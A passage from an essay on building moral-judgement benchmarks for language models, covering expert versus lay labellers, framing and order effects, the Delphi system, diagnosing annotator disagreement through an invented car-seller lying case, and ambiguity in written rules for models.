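The philosopher Michael Devitt disagrees, at least where judgements of language are concerned. Hansen (2015) sets out Devitt's argument in *Experimental Philosophy of Language*. Devitt compares a judgement about what a name refers to with a judgement about whether an animal is an echidna. Anyone's opinion is some evidence, but the opinion of someone who has studied echidnas is better. He thinks the judgements of linguists and philosophers of language are likewise better evidence on questions of language.

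Hansen reviews several relevant experiments. Culbertson and Gross (2009) asked four groups to rate the acceptability of 73 sentences from a linguistics textbook. People with doctorates in linguistics agreed with one another no more than students who had studied some cognitive science but no syntax. Only the group with no such background agreed less. Sprouse and colleagues (2013) tested 936 people on 150 pairs of sentences from a leading linguistics journal, where authors had relied mostly on their own judgement. The participants' judgements matched the published ones about 95% of the time.

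Machery (2012) gave a version of the Gödel story to language specialists and academics from other fields. Among semanticists and philosophers of language, 86.4% said that the name refers to the man who took the credit, compared with 68.7% of discourse analysts, historical linguists and sociolinguists, and 76.9% of academics from other fields. Both groups of specialists study language, so a builder who wanted "expert" labels would get different labels depending on which group she asked.

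None of these studies tested moral words, but they suggest that a little practice with the task helps and that a doctorate adds little. Lay speakers who have done some practice items are therefore the sensible choice for labelling the meaning of "lie".

The argument from ownership does not apply to "wrong", because knowing what the word means does not tell anyone which acts are wrong. The best argument for lay respondents here is the more modest one that everyone has had years of practice at making moral judgements and hearing objections to them, and nobody has a proven record of getting them right. A mixed group may also notice things that people with similar lives would miss.

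### Rawls's competent judges

In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), Rawls proposed testing moral principles against the judgements of "competent judges". A competent judge has at least average intelligence and knows what one would expect an intelligent adult to know about the world and the likely results of common actions. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She can also imagine what other people's interests are like for them.

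Even a competent judge can give a poor answer, so Rawls counted only her "considered" judgements. She must have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, have looked into the facts, and have given each side a fair hearing. She must feel certain, and her answer must be stable over time. She also must not reach it by consciously applying a moral principle, since Rawls wanted to use the answers to test principles.

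These criteria don't require training in philosophy, so a fair-minded nurse could meet them. Cleverness is not enough, so a professor who never listens would not qualify. A utilitarian who works out each verdict from her theory would not be giving considered judgements. Rawls also refused to define competence by the verdicts a person gives, so a builder who followed him could not keep replacing respondents until they agreed.

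Rawls's conditions are hard for a benchmark to meet. A crowd worker who is paid per item and sees three sentences about a stranger can't look into the facts or hear each side. A builder could at least select for some of the qualities Rawls lists, for example by asking candidates to state the best case against their own verdict.

### The claim that philosophers are trained for this

Many philosophers argue that their judgements about hypothetical cases should be more reliable than other people's because they have spent years studying such cases, much as a lawyer's judgements about contracts are more reliable. This argument is known as the expertise defence, because philosophers use it to defend their methods against surveys of lay people. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and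 think that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though philosophers have a stake in the answer.

The defence has some independent support. Studies have found that philosophers do unusually well on a test of simple sums with tempting wrong answers, and that graduate students in philosophy are much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. But as Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral Intuitions*, the defence also requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, in the sense that irrelevant factors affect them less.

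Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with one irrelevant factor, the order in which people read moral scenarios. Order affected the judgements of professional philosophers and two comparison groups to a similar extent. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them accepted that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect.

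Critics could reply that some of those philosophers did not specialise in such cases, had no settled view or answered too fast. The follow-up study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), addresses each objection. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people whose graduate degrees were in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors specialising in ethics.

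Each participant read two stories in which a runaway boxcar threatens five people. In Switch, someone can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by putting one person in its path, either by pushing him (Push) or by opening a trapdoor with a lever (Drop). Participants rated the action from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. Half had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

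On average, Switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Of the participants who saw Push and Switch, 24% gave both actions the same rating if Switch came first, but 45% did if Push came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other participants. The reflection instructions roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effect.

Philosophers who specialised in ethics were no less affected by the order of the cases. When Switch came first, 26% of them rated the two actions the same, and when it came second, 56% did. The other philosophers moved from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. A benchmark builder who polled these specialists would record that the cases differ if Switch came first, and that they are equivalent if it came second.

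The study also included a well-known test of wording. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each option, and others read how many would die. The majority answer again changed with the wording. In this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

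### What the experiments leave open

David Mandel has argued that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the safe option more attractive. If so, the philosophers could have been responding sensibly to the words. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario people read as on the first, but answers to the second moved towards what people had said about the opposite wording. They accept that some other explanation might show the answers to be rational.

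The effect on principles is also less well established than the effect on cases. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the principle about means and side effects after one order and 62% after the other, so the earlier result did not replicate.

The experiments also don't show that philosophers are no better at ethics than anyone else. The 2015 comparison group consisted of highly educated academics, so the results are little guide to how philosophers compare with the general public. All the cases in that study were invented emergencies with several lives at stake, unlike everyday moral problems. Fifteen seconds of enforced thought is also very different from writing a paper, showing it to hostile colleagues and revising it. Philosophers may be better at that kind of work even if their first verdicts are no steadier than other people's.

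A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, has results slightly more favourable to moral philosophers. It tested them and lay people for five kinds of bias in a large online experiment. Taking the five scenarios together, the wording affected both groups' judgements, and the effect was somewhat larger among lay people, though not significantly. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Lay people's agreement that he should do it depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, while the philosophers showed no significant effect.

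A reader asked about this in the comments, and the person who replied said that the shark result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but that they still expected it to replicate. Horvath and Wiegmann also say that nobody can work out by reflection alone which biases philosophers will resist.

A builder who replaces a crowd with ethicists still has to protect her labels by randomising the order of items and varying their wording. She would probably get more from the ethicists' training by asking them to draw distinctions, raise objections or write rubrics than by counting their votes.

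### Delphi and the authority of averages

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on whatever situation a user typed in. Its developers had trained it on moral judgements from earlier datasets, including Social-Chem-101, and many of those judgements came from crowd workers. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi called it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and users soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and later it made users tick three boxes before asking anything.

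Talat and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the Delphi project itself as well as to its bad answers. Delphi's developers had called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people think. Talat and colleagues replied that it was an inconsistent model of normative ethics, since it issued verdicts about what is right. They also argued that modelling ethics by averaging individual judgements leads to contradictions.

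Suppose, for example, that three people each judge three statements about the car seller, and that each person's judgements are consistent with one another.

| | He deceived the buyer | Deceiving a buyer is always wrong | He did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Different majorities hold that the seller deceived the buyer, that deceiving a buyer is always wrong, and that the seller did nothing wrong. A model that learned all three majority answers perfectly would contradict itself, though no respondent did. So averaging the answers cannot give them the authority of a considered moral view, because there may be no coherent view behind them.

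The developers answered in a revised version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi. They compared their work with the World Values Survey, which records people's values in many countries. The survey describes norms but is not a tool for creating or enforcing them. Saying that everyone should follow the most common opinion requires a further argument, which the developers did not claim to have. They also strongly opposed using Delphi to make real decisions.

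Comparing Delphi to a survey is a good reply to anyone who thinks that predicting moral opinion is the same as endorsing it, but the comparison fits less well with what users saw. A survey reports that 70% of some group said "wrong", whereas Delphi's output was just "It's wrong", which looks like advice. Its developers warned that people tend to attribute communicative intent to text from a model. The comparison would have been much closer if the output had been "Most American crowd workers would call this wrong".

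The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), is more specific about whose opinions are involved. It presents Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States, and it appeals to Rawls as the basis for the approach. Naming the group answers part of the criticism, because predictions about a named group can be checked. The appeal to Rawls is harder to accept, because he wanted judgements from people who had examined a case carefully and had shown certain qualities of mind, whereas researchers generally get crowd labels from paid services without selecting for either.

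### Comparing models with lay people and philosophers

Some researchers compare a model's answers with those of several groups without treating any group's answers as correct. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, for example that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die when this saves more people.

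The human answers came from an earlier study of 282 lay people and of philosophers grouped by the moral theory they accept. The philosophers' scores varied with their theories, so there was no single expert answer to compare the models with. Most models rejected instrumental harm more strongly than lay people did, and many endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly. This combination matched neither the lay average nor any of the theories.

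Marraffini and colleagues say that larger models come closer to lay people. Their figures support this for beneficence but not for harm:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Mistral 7B (a small model) | 5.58 | 3.22 |

GPT-4 is almost exactly at the lay average on beneficence, but Gemini and Claude are below it. On harm, the small Mistral model is closer to lay people than any of the three large ones. Which model counts as closer to people therefore depends on which statements the test contains.

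A study can also ask lay people to judge a model's answers against an expert's. In "AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise" (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings are good evidence of what advice the public finds acceptable, but weaker evidence that the advice was right, since participants may have rewarded a warm tone or a tidy explanation.

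### When departure from lay opinion is an error

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from human moral ratings than its smaller ones, the opposite of the trend Marraffini and colleagues describe. He asked 21 models to rate 116 one-sentence descriptions of possible wrongs from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared the ratings with those of a US sample from a 2015 study. On average, the models were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and what the survey calls violations of sanctity.

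The two studies used different questions, models and respondents, so their results need not conflict. Kirgis infers his trend from a two-dimensional plot of the scores, and he warns that his results are preliminary and rest on one human sample. The human data are also about ten years older than the newest models he tested, and opinion may have changed since. Neither study covers current models.

If the trend is real, whether it is a fault depends on what the human ratings are for. Kirgis asked the models to rate how wrong each act was, not to predict what Americans would say. A model could give an unusual rating of its own and still predict the American average accurately, so the gap does not show that larger models understand public opinion less well.

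The size of the gap is little help in finding out what is right, so one has to look at the cases. The survey includes breaches of social convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most models rated these breaches at about 0, while the human average was higher. It is hard to see why keeping an old phone would be morally wrong, and some respondents may have used the scale to say that it was odd. The models that depart from lay opinion on this item are probably right.

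Another item describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The gap between models and people was largest on loyalty items like this one, which the models judged more leniently. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may conflict with honesty, which companies train their models to value. Perhaps the joke does no harm and the lenient answer is right, or perhaps that answer overlooks something colleagues owe one another. Calling the gap either an error or progress would require an argument about loyalty.

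For a public standard, the pattern of answers matters more than any one answer. Each lenient verdict on loyalty might be defensible, but Kirgis notes that the models' priorities resemble those of American liberals. If every departure goes the same way, conservative users will find that an adviser used by everyone regularly gives less weight to what they care about. They could reasonably object to that even if they accepted many of the individual answers. A builder could not detect this problem from an overall average, but could test for it by asking people with different politics which answers they would accept.

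### What a benchmark should report about its respondents

Readers can make these distinctions only if the builder tells them who answered. Clausen and colleagues found that ETHICS gives no demographic information about its annotators and Social-Chem-101 gives only limited information. Marraffini and colleagues report more about their 282 lay respondents, whose mean age was 39. Of these, 178 were women, 80% had attended college or other higher education, and most completed the questionnaire in English. They also cite a Spanish-language study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries, which found similar averages of 3.88 for beneficence and 3.38 for harm. This similarity makes it less likely that the lay averages are peculiar to one small sample, though Marraffini and colleagues rightly do not claim that those averages represent humanity.

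The builder should report more than the respondents' age and sex, and which other details matter depends on her purpose. For a forecast of opinion, she should report the population, the sampling method and the date. If the answers are meant to clarify a concept, she should explain what counted as competence with it, how many people she excluded and how they had answered. For expert labels, she should give the experts' specialities and, where relevant, the moral theories they accept. For a public standard, she should say which affected groups took part and give their answers separately. In every case she should report the exact question, the order of the items and the number of people who gave each answer.

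For the invented car seller item, a short note would do:

> This label records what adults in Britain said in March 2026. We drew 1,000 people at random from a national panel, and 640 replied. We excluded 22 who failed a question about the story, 15 of whom had said the seller lied. Of the remaining 618 people, 433 said he lied, 160 said he did not, and 25 were unsure. We randomised the order of the items. We did not ask whether he acted wrongly, and we did not recruit car dealers separately.

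## Finding out why respondents disagree and repairing the question

A builder who gets a split vote on "Did the seller lie?" cannot tell from the count why respondents disagree. Some may not have read the story, some may have assumed different facts, and some may use "lie" in a different sense. These causes need different repairs, and the builder can test for most of them by asking a few more questions.

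### Seven causes and their checks

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Retest: the same people answer again after a week or two | Many individuals change their answers |
| Misreading | A comprehension question about something the story states | People who get the fact wrong mostly give the same verdict |
| Facts filled in differently | An added fact: two versions of the story settle an open point in different ways | The versions get clearly different verdicts |
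| Conversational implication | A paraphrase, or a separate question about blame | "Lied" becomes less common once people can criticise the seller in another way |
| Two senses of the word | Paraphrases in plainer words, and a set of similar cases | People agree on the paraphrases, and each person follows one rule across the cases |
| A borderline case | Matched pairs of cases that differ in one feature | "Lied" becomes less common by small steps, and people draw the line in different places |
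| Moral disagreement | A request for a reason | People agree about what happened but cite different obligations |

It makes sense to check first whether respondents misread the story, because someone who did will give puzzling answers to every later question. Several causes can operate at once, so the builder should keep looking after she finds one.

People who label other kinds of text disagree for the same reasons. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a paper on labelling toxic online comments, describes raters who fill in missing context differently. A rater who assumes that an angry comment is a reply to a toxic one may not call the angry comment toxic. The paper also cites a finding that raters changed their judgements of most comments when they saw more context.

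Asking for reasons can reveal a problem that the other checks miss. *COBIAS* (2024), a study of tests for bias in language models, asked annotators to judge whether pieces of context were relevant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Interviews showed that the annotators understood "context" differently. One, who had said yes to 95.8% of the items, cared only about whether the wording was correct, while two others wanted material details. A retest would not have revealed this, since each annotator could have given the same answers again.

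### The car seller, starting from 60 to 40

The numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred people read the story of the car seller, who knows about the previous owner's accident but doesn't mention it. When asked whether he lied, 120 say yes and 80 say no.

Two weeks later the same people answer again, with the item mixed in among others so that fewer of them remember it. Ten move from yes to no, and ten move from no to yes. The count is still 120 to 80, so a builder who compared only the totals would miss the changes. If the changes come entirely from people who click at random, there are probably about 40 such people, since about half of them would click the same answer twice by chance. Their votes split evenly and pull the total towards 50–50. Without them, the other 160 people are still divided 100 to 60, so random clicking cannot explain why they disagree.

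The retest also helps show whether people have settled views or are all unsure and lean slightly towards yes. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that the same spread of labels can come from one uncertain judgement or from several definite ones. If each of the 200 people had a 60% chance of saying yes on each occasion, about 96 would change their answers between rounds. Only 20 do, so most people have a settled view.

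Next, the builder asks whether the car had been in an accident before the seller bought it. Twenty people say that it had not, and 16 of them had also said that the seller did not lie, understandably, because they took his reply to be the whole truth. Of the other 180 people, 116 (64%) had said that he lied.

The story does not say what the seller was trying to do, so the builder writes two versions and gives each to 200 new people, all of whom pass the comprehension question. In one version, the seller chooses his words so that the buyer will think the car has never crashed, and 70% say he lied. In the other, he answers in a hurry and doesn't notice that he has left anything out, and 35% say he lied. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about ten points, but not one of 35. The earlier figure of 64% fits with about five in six of the original readers having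 assumed that he meant to mislead. The builder keeps the version in which the seller chooses his words to mislead, because that is the case she wanted to ask about.

Some of the 70% may still have said "lied" only because "no, he didn't lie" sounds like an excuse for him. Wiegmann and Willemsen had this worry about their own car salesman. To test it, the builder asks another 200 people whether the seller is to blame for misleading the buyer and only then asks whether he lied. Now 54% say that he lied. She also gives a further 200 people three options:

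- He lied (52%).
- He did not lie, but he is to blame for misleading the buyer (44%).
- He did nothing wrong (4%).

The two methods give nearly the same figure, so roughly one respondent in six probably used "lied" to express blame. Using both was worthwhile because adding an answer option can itself introduce error.

### How answer options changed the verdict on lying

The car seller said something he knew to be true. *The Truth about Lying* (Turri and Turri, 2015) studied a man who says something that he believes is false but is actually true. On the usual definition he has lied, since a liar need only believe that his statement is false.

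In Turri and Turri's first experiment, participants read about Jacob, whom federal agents ask where his friend Mary is. He thinks that she is at her brother's house and, to protect her, says that she is at the grocery store. By chance, she really is at the grocery store. Some participants were asked whether Jacob lied and others whether he told the truth. Across both questions, 78.3% answered that he lied or did not tell the truth. Only 8% gave one of those answers about a version in which Jacob tried to be honest but was mistaken about where Mary was.

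Turri and Turri suspected that the yes-or-no format had produced this result. Participants might have answered from Jacob's point of view or said "lied" because they disapproved of him. In a second experiment, they therefore let people say whether Jacob tried to tell the truth or a lie, and whether he succeeded. Of the 41 people who read about the dishonest but true statement, 88% chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie." Only two (5%) said he had succeeded. In a third experiment, participants chose between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied." Only 10% said he actually did lie when his statement was true, compared with 90% when it was false. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

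Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) replied that the new options were the problem. If a speaker lies whenever he says something he believes to be false, it makes little sense to say that Jacob tried to lie and failed. A respondent who thinks of lying this way may therefore take "failed" to mean that Jacob's statement turned out to be true. So they stated that fact in both options. In the first, Jacob succeeded in telling a lie "although what he said turned out to be true", and in the second he failed "because what he said turned out to be true". With this wording, 72% chose the first option. The same change to Turri and Turri's third experiment brought the share who said he lied to 81%.

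They also tried the format on a case with an obvious answer, in which Jacob makes a promise, tries to keep it and fails. Most participants chose "He tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", even though he did make one.

A later experiment checked what people mean by such answers. In the story, Karen thinks that her children swam in her neighbour's pool while he was away, and she tells him that they didn't, which happens to be true. Given two options, 266 people chose "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie." They then had to classify that answer themselves or predict how a researcher would classify it, and 154 of them chose "Karen did lie". When people had answered a plain yes-or-no question instead, more than nine in ten classified their answers consistently. Another experiment tested the worry about point of view by telling some participants to answer from their own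 perspective and use every fact in the story. About 73% said that Karen lied, whether or not they received this instruction.

On this evidence, most English speakers count a dishonest statement as a lie even if it happens to be true. Marsili's *Lying by promising* also reports evidence from tests of insincere promises against the view that a lie must be false. The revised options are not perfect, since someone who thinks that Jacob didn't lie might still reject "because what he said turned out to be true" as a bad reason. But the plain question avoids that problem and gives similar figures. The answers of a steady minority of 20% to 30% still need an explanation.

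A benchmark builder can adapt the promise test by trying her answer options on a case that nobody disputes. In the invented example, she gives the three options about the car to another group and changes the seller's reply to "It has never been in an accident." If 193 out of 200 choose "He lied", the options work as she intended. If half choose "He did not lie, but he is to blame", she can learn little from the 44% who chose it in the original case.

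Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, separately measured how much a model's answers change with the form of the question and how uncertain they are within each form. The same distinction helps with people. If the vote moves when the builder rewords the question, she should examine the wording, but if it stays at about 53 to 47 however she asks, she should examine what respondents take the disputed concept to mean.

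### Two senses, a borderline case or a moral dispute

In the invented example, the builder replaces "lie" with plainer words. She asks 200 people whether the seller said anything he believed to be false, and 188 say no. She asks whether he deliberately gave the buyer a false impression, and 190 say yes. So the respondents agree about what he did and disagree only about whether to call it a lie.

To find out whether "lie" has two senses here or is vague, she shows the same people ten short stories in which a speaker says something true but misleading. She arranges them in steps, from a general compliment about a car to a reply that makes sense only as a denial. Neighbouring stories differ in only one feature, such as whether the buyer asked a direct question. If "lie" has two senses, most people should say "lied" about nearly all ten stories or about almost none. If it is vague, most people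 should say "lied" about some stories and not others, and different people should switch at different points.

Suppose that 84 people say "lied" in at least nine stories, 72 say it in at most one, and the other 44 fall in between. Then most respondents seem to follow one of two rules, and about a fifth treat lying as a matter of degree. This does not prove that the word is ambiguous, because the two large groups might share a single vague concept, with one habitually applying it broadly and the other narrowly. The distinction matters less for labelling, because in either case the builder has found two readings that many competent speakers use consistently.

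Finally, she asks people to explain their verdicts on the seller. Those who say he lied mostly write that he meant to fool the buyer, and those who say he didn't lie mostly write that his statement was true. Six write that buyers ought to look up a car's history themselves. These six disagree morally with the others, but they are too few to account for the split. If the question had been "Did he do wrong?", such reasons might have accounted for most of the split. People can also make up a one-line reason after reaching their verdict, so longer interviews are a better way to find out why they disagree.

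### Disagreement that persists with more raters

In "Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that some disagreements persisted as they collected more ratings. This challenged the view, which most researchers in language processing had held for many years, that disagreement was noise that a larger panel would average away. According to "The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing" (2020), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked at five popular datasets with high reported agreement and showed that people still disagreed about particular examples. A benchmark can therefore have high average agreement even if people are deeply split on some of its items.

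The 2020 paper had a related problem with a different cause. It concerns sentences such as "She started the book", where the reader has to supply an activity, perhaps reading or writing. People disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a scenario other than the first one that occurred to them. Such a respondent might change her answer after seeing an alternative, so the added-fact check would help.

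More recently, *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined why workers give different answers about how one piece of text relates to the next, for example as cause or as explanation. It attributed 31% of cases to inherent ambiguity. But the workers had seen only a sentence or two on either side, and the paper says their answers could depend on the wider context they imagined. In one fragment of a novel, they could not tell how the characters were related. More of the novel might have settled that, in which case the ambiguity came from how little of it they were shown. A builder should try adding the missing facts before calling an item inherently unsettled.

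Agreement does not prove that an item is clear either. In one example from the 2022 study of inference, 82 of 100 annotators took technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics. They had mostly settled on the same reading, although other kinds of technology can advance too. Running the checks only on items with split votes would miss cases like this, so a builder should also run them on a random sample of items that people agree on.

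### Four ways to repair the item

Once the builder knows the cause, she can usually choose between four repairs.

If respondents disagree because they misread the item or because it left out facts, she should rewrite it. For the car seller, she would state that the previous owner crashed the car and that the seller chose his words to hide it. New respondents should answer the new version, since people who have seen the old one may remember what they said.

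She can split the question into one for each sense of "lie". Instead of "Did the seller lie?", she asks whether he said anything he believed to be false (labelled "no") and whether he deliberately gave a false impression (labelled "yes"). In the invented example, 94% of respondents support the first label and 95% support the second. A model that gets both right has understood what the seller did. However, the new questions don't contain the word "lie", so they don't test how the model uses it.

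She can stipulate a definition by beginning the item with "In this question, 'to lie' means to say something you believe to be false in order to deceive someone". The label is then "no".

Or she can keep the original question and mark it as unsettled. She records how many people gave each answer and the readings she found, and counts neither answer as an error. How to score a model on such an item is a separate problem. This is the honest choice for a borderline case, and usually for a moral disagreement too, where better wording would not make people agree.

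She could also delete the item, but that makes sense only if nobody can understand it.

### Does a definition change the subject?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic defence of stipulation in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He described explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, useful for stating general truths and as simple as these other aims allow. Zoologists did something like this with "fish", a word people once applied to whales. The narrower scientific concept excludes whales, and zoologists can say much more about the animals that remain. Carnap held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly true or false.

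The narrow definition of "lie" does fairly well by these standards. It is simple, it covers plain falsehoods, and it gives a clear answer about the car seller. Its main weakness is similarity, since about half of the respondents in the example call the seller a liar even when they can blame him without using that word. A definition that covered all deliberate deception would include him, but it would also include someone who packs a suitcase so that her neighbours will think she is going away, which few people would call a lie. Defining a lie as "deliberately deceiving someone by what you say" avoids this problem.

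P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method in an essay published in 1963. He argued that if someone is puzzled by an ordinary concept, replacing it with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the puzzle unsolved. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool.

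The choice between them depends on what a benchmark is meant to measure. If the builder wants to know whether a model uses "lie" as its users do, Strawson's objection applies in full, because a model can follow the stipulated definition perfectly and still mislead people with its everyday use of the word. If she wants to know whether the model recognises false statements made to deceive, a definition does no harm and may help, since a wrong answer can no longer come from a different sense of "lie".

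She can also ask the question both with and without the definition. If a model answers "no" with the narrow definition and "yes" without it, it can apply the definition, but its ordinary use of the word matches that of the people who call the seller a liar. If it answers "yes" both times, it has either misread the story or ignored the definition. It is worth giving both versions to people too, because they may also keep using a word in its usual sense after reading a new definition.

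### The same problem in written rules for models

The rules that companies write for their models' behavior contain many of the same words. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model, Claude, which it hopes will be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". Anthropic uses ethical words like these in their ordinary meaning. By "good values" it means care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

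This approach avoids Strawson's objection, because the subject stays the same, but it leaves open whatever ordinary usage leaves open. Where speakers agree about what counts as good or cruel, the instruction is clear enough. Where competent speakers disagree about a case, a model has to choose a reading, and the ordinary meaning doesn't settle which one. More detailed rules don't remove this problem, and Anthropic may find it acceptable because it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

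In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested a much more detailed document, OpenAI's published specification for its models. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text and 5,000 responses to difficult requests, and asked whether each response complied. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 67.5% for Claude and o3 to 76.8% for o3 and Gemini.

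These percentages overstate the judges' agreement, because judges who flagged responses at random at the same rates would still agree about 52% of the time. The judges actually agreed about 72% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which here gives (72 − 52) / (100 − 52), or about 0.42.

One of the disputed responses closely resembles the car seller's reply. A parent asks for a home-schooling science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the model provides one. The o3 judge found no false statements in it and passed it. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories conflicts with the specification's requirement of factual accuracy. Both judges saw the same response but disagreed over whether "factual" rules out a misleading omission. Zhang and colleagues read the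 judges' explanations and found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, and few from oversight or error. They propose defining terms more clearly and adding examples where judges disagree.

They also found that divergent answers can help locate faulty rules. The judges flagged the answers of all five OpenAI models in 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, but in 5.1% of a sample where those models had answered very differently from one another. Some of these cases involved conflicting rules, such as assuming good intentions while withholding risky information. However, a hard scenario can produce both varied answers and frequent failures even when the rules are not at fault, so a person still has to read the flagged cases.

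In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. They asked five openly available models, one rule at a time, whether responses in real conversations complied. At least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two of them. One of those two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to an answer about, for example, a spreadsheet.

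Some of this disagreement may be random error. If each of five judges made a random mistake one time in ten, at least one would differ from the others in about 41% of conversations, even under a clear rule. Random mistakes alone would produce disagreement in 85% of conversations only if each judge were wrong about a third of the time, so unclear wording is a more likely explanation for the disagreement on the worst two rules.

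He and colleagues tried two repairs, both borrowed from law. One was to tell every judge to interpret a rule in the same way, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement, and the judges disagreed most, or close to it, when they got no such instruction. The instruction works like a stipulation, since it leaves the rule unchanged but gives the judges less freedom in reading it.

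The other repair was to rewrite the rule. A single model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different legal approach to interpretation each time. He et al. measured disagreement by the entropy of these judgements, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share in which the model found that the response complied with the rule. Entropy is 0 when all twelve judgements agree and 1 when they split evenly. Another model then proposed new wordings, and the procedure favoured those that lowered the entropy. Average entropy for the five rules they tried started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell to below 0.1.

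These are large improvements, but some of them may come from weaker rules. One original rule requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while its replacement requires only that a response not "promote or condone" them. (This follows the paper's list of rules; its discussion swaps the old and new wordings.) A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but judges could easily disagree about whether it satisfies the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings did not see a substantial change in meaning, but the new rule requires less. He and colleagues accept that rewriting can shift a rule's meaning, and one version of their method penalises large edits to limit this. They also say that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

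Limiting the size of edits is not enough, because a small edit can still reverse a verdict. Before rewriting a rule or benchmark question, its author could write down a dozen cases whose answers she is sure of, including some that the original wording barely covers. If a new wording changes any of those answers, she should reject it, even if the judges agree closely when they apply it.

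## Scoring a model when human answers are divided

Suppose the builder has repaired the question as far as she can, and 60% of her respondents still say that the car seller lied while 40% say he didn't. She then has to score three models on this item. The first always answers that he lied. The second gives that answer 60% of the time, at random, and otherwise answers that he didn't. The third model answers that it depends on whether a true statement can be a lie.

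| Scoring rule | Always "he lied" | "He lied" 60% of the time | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
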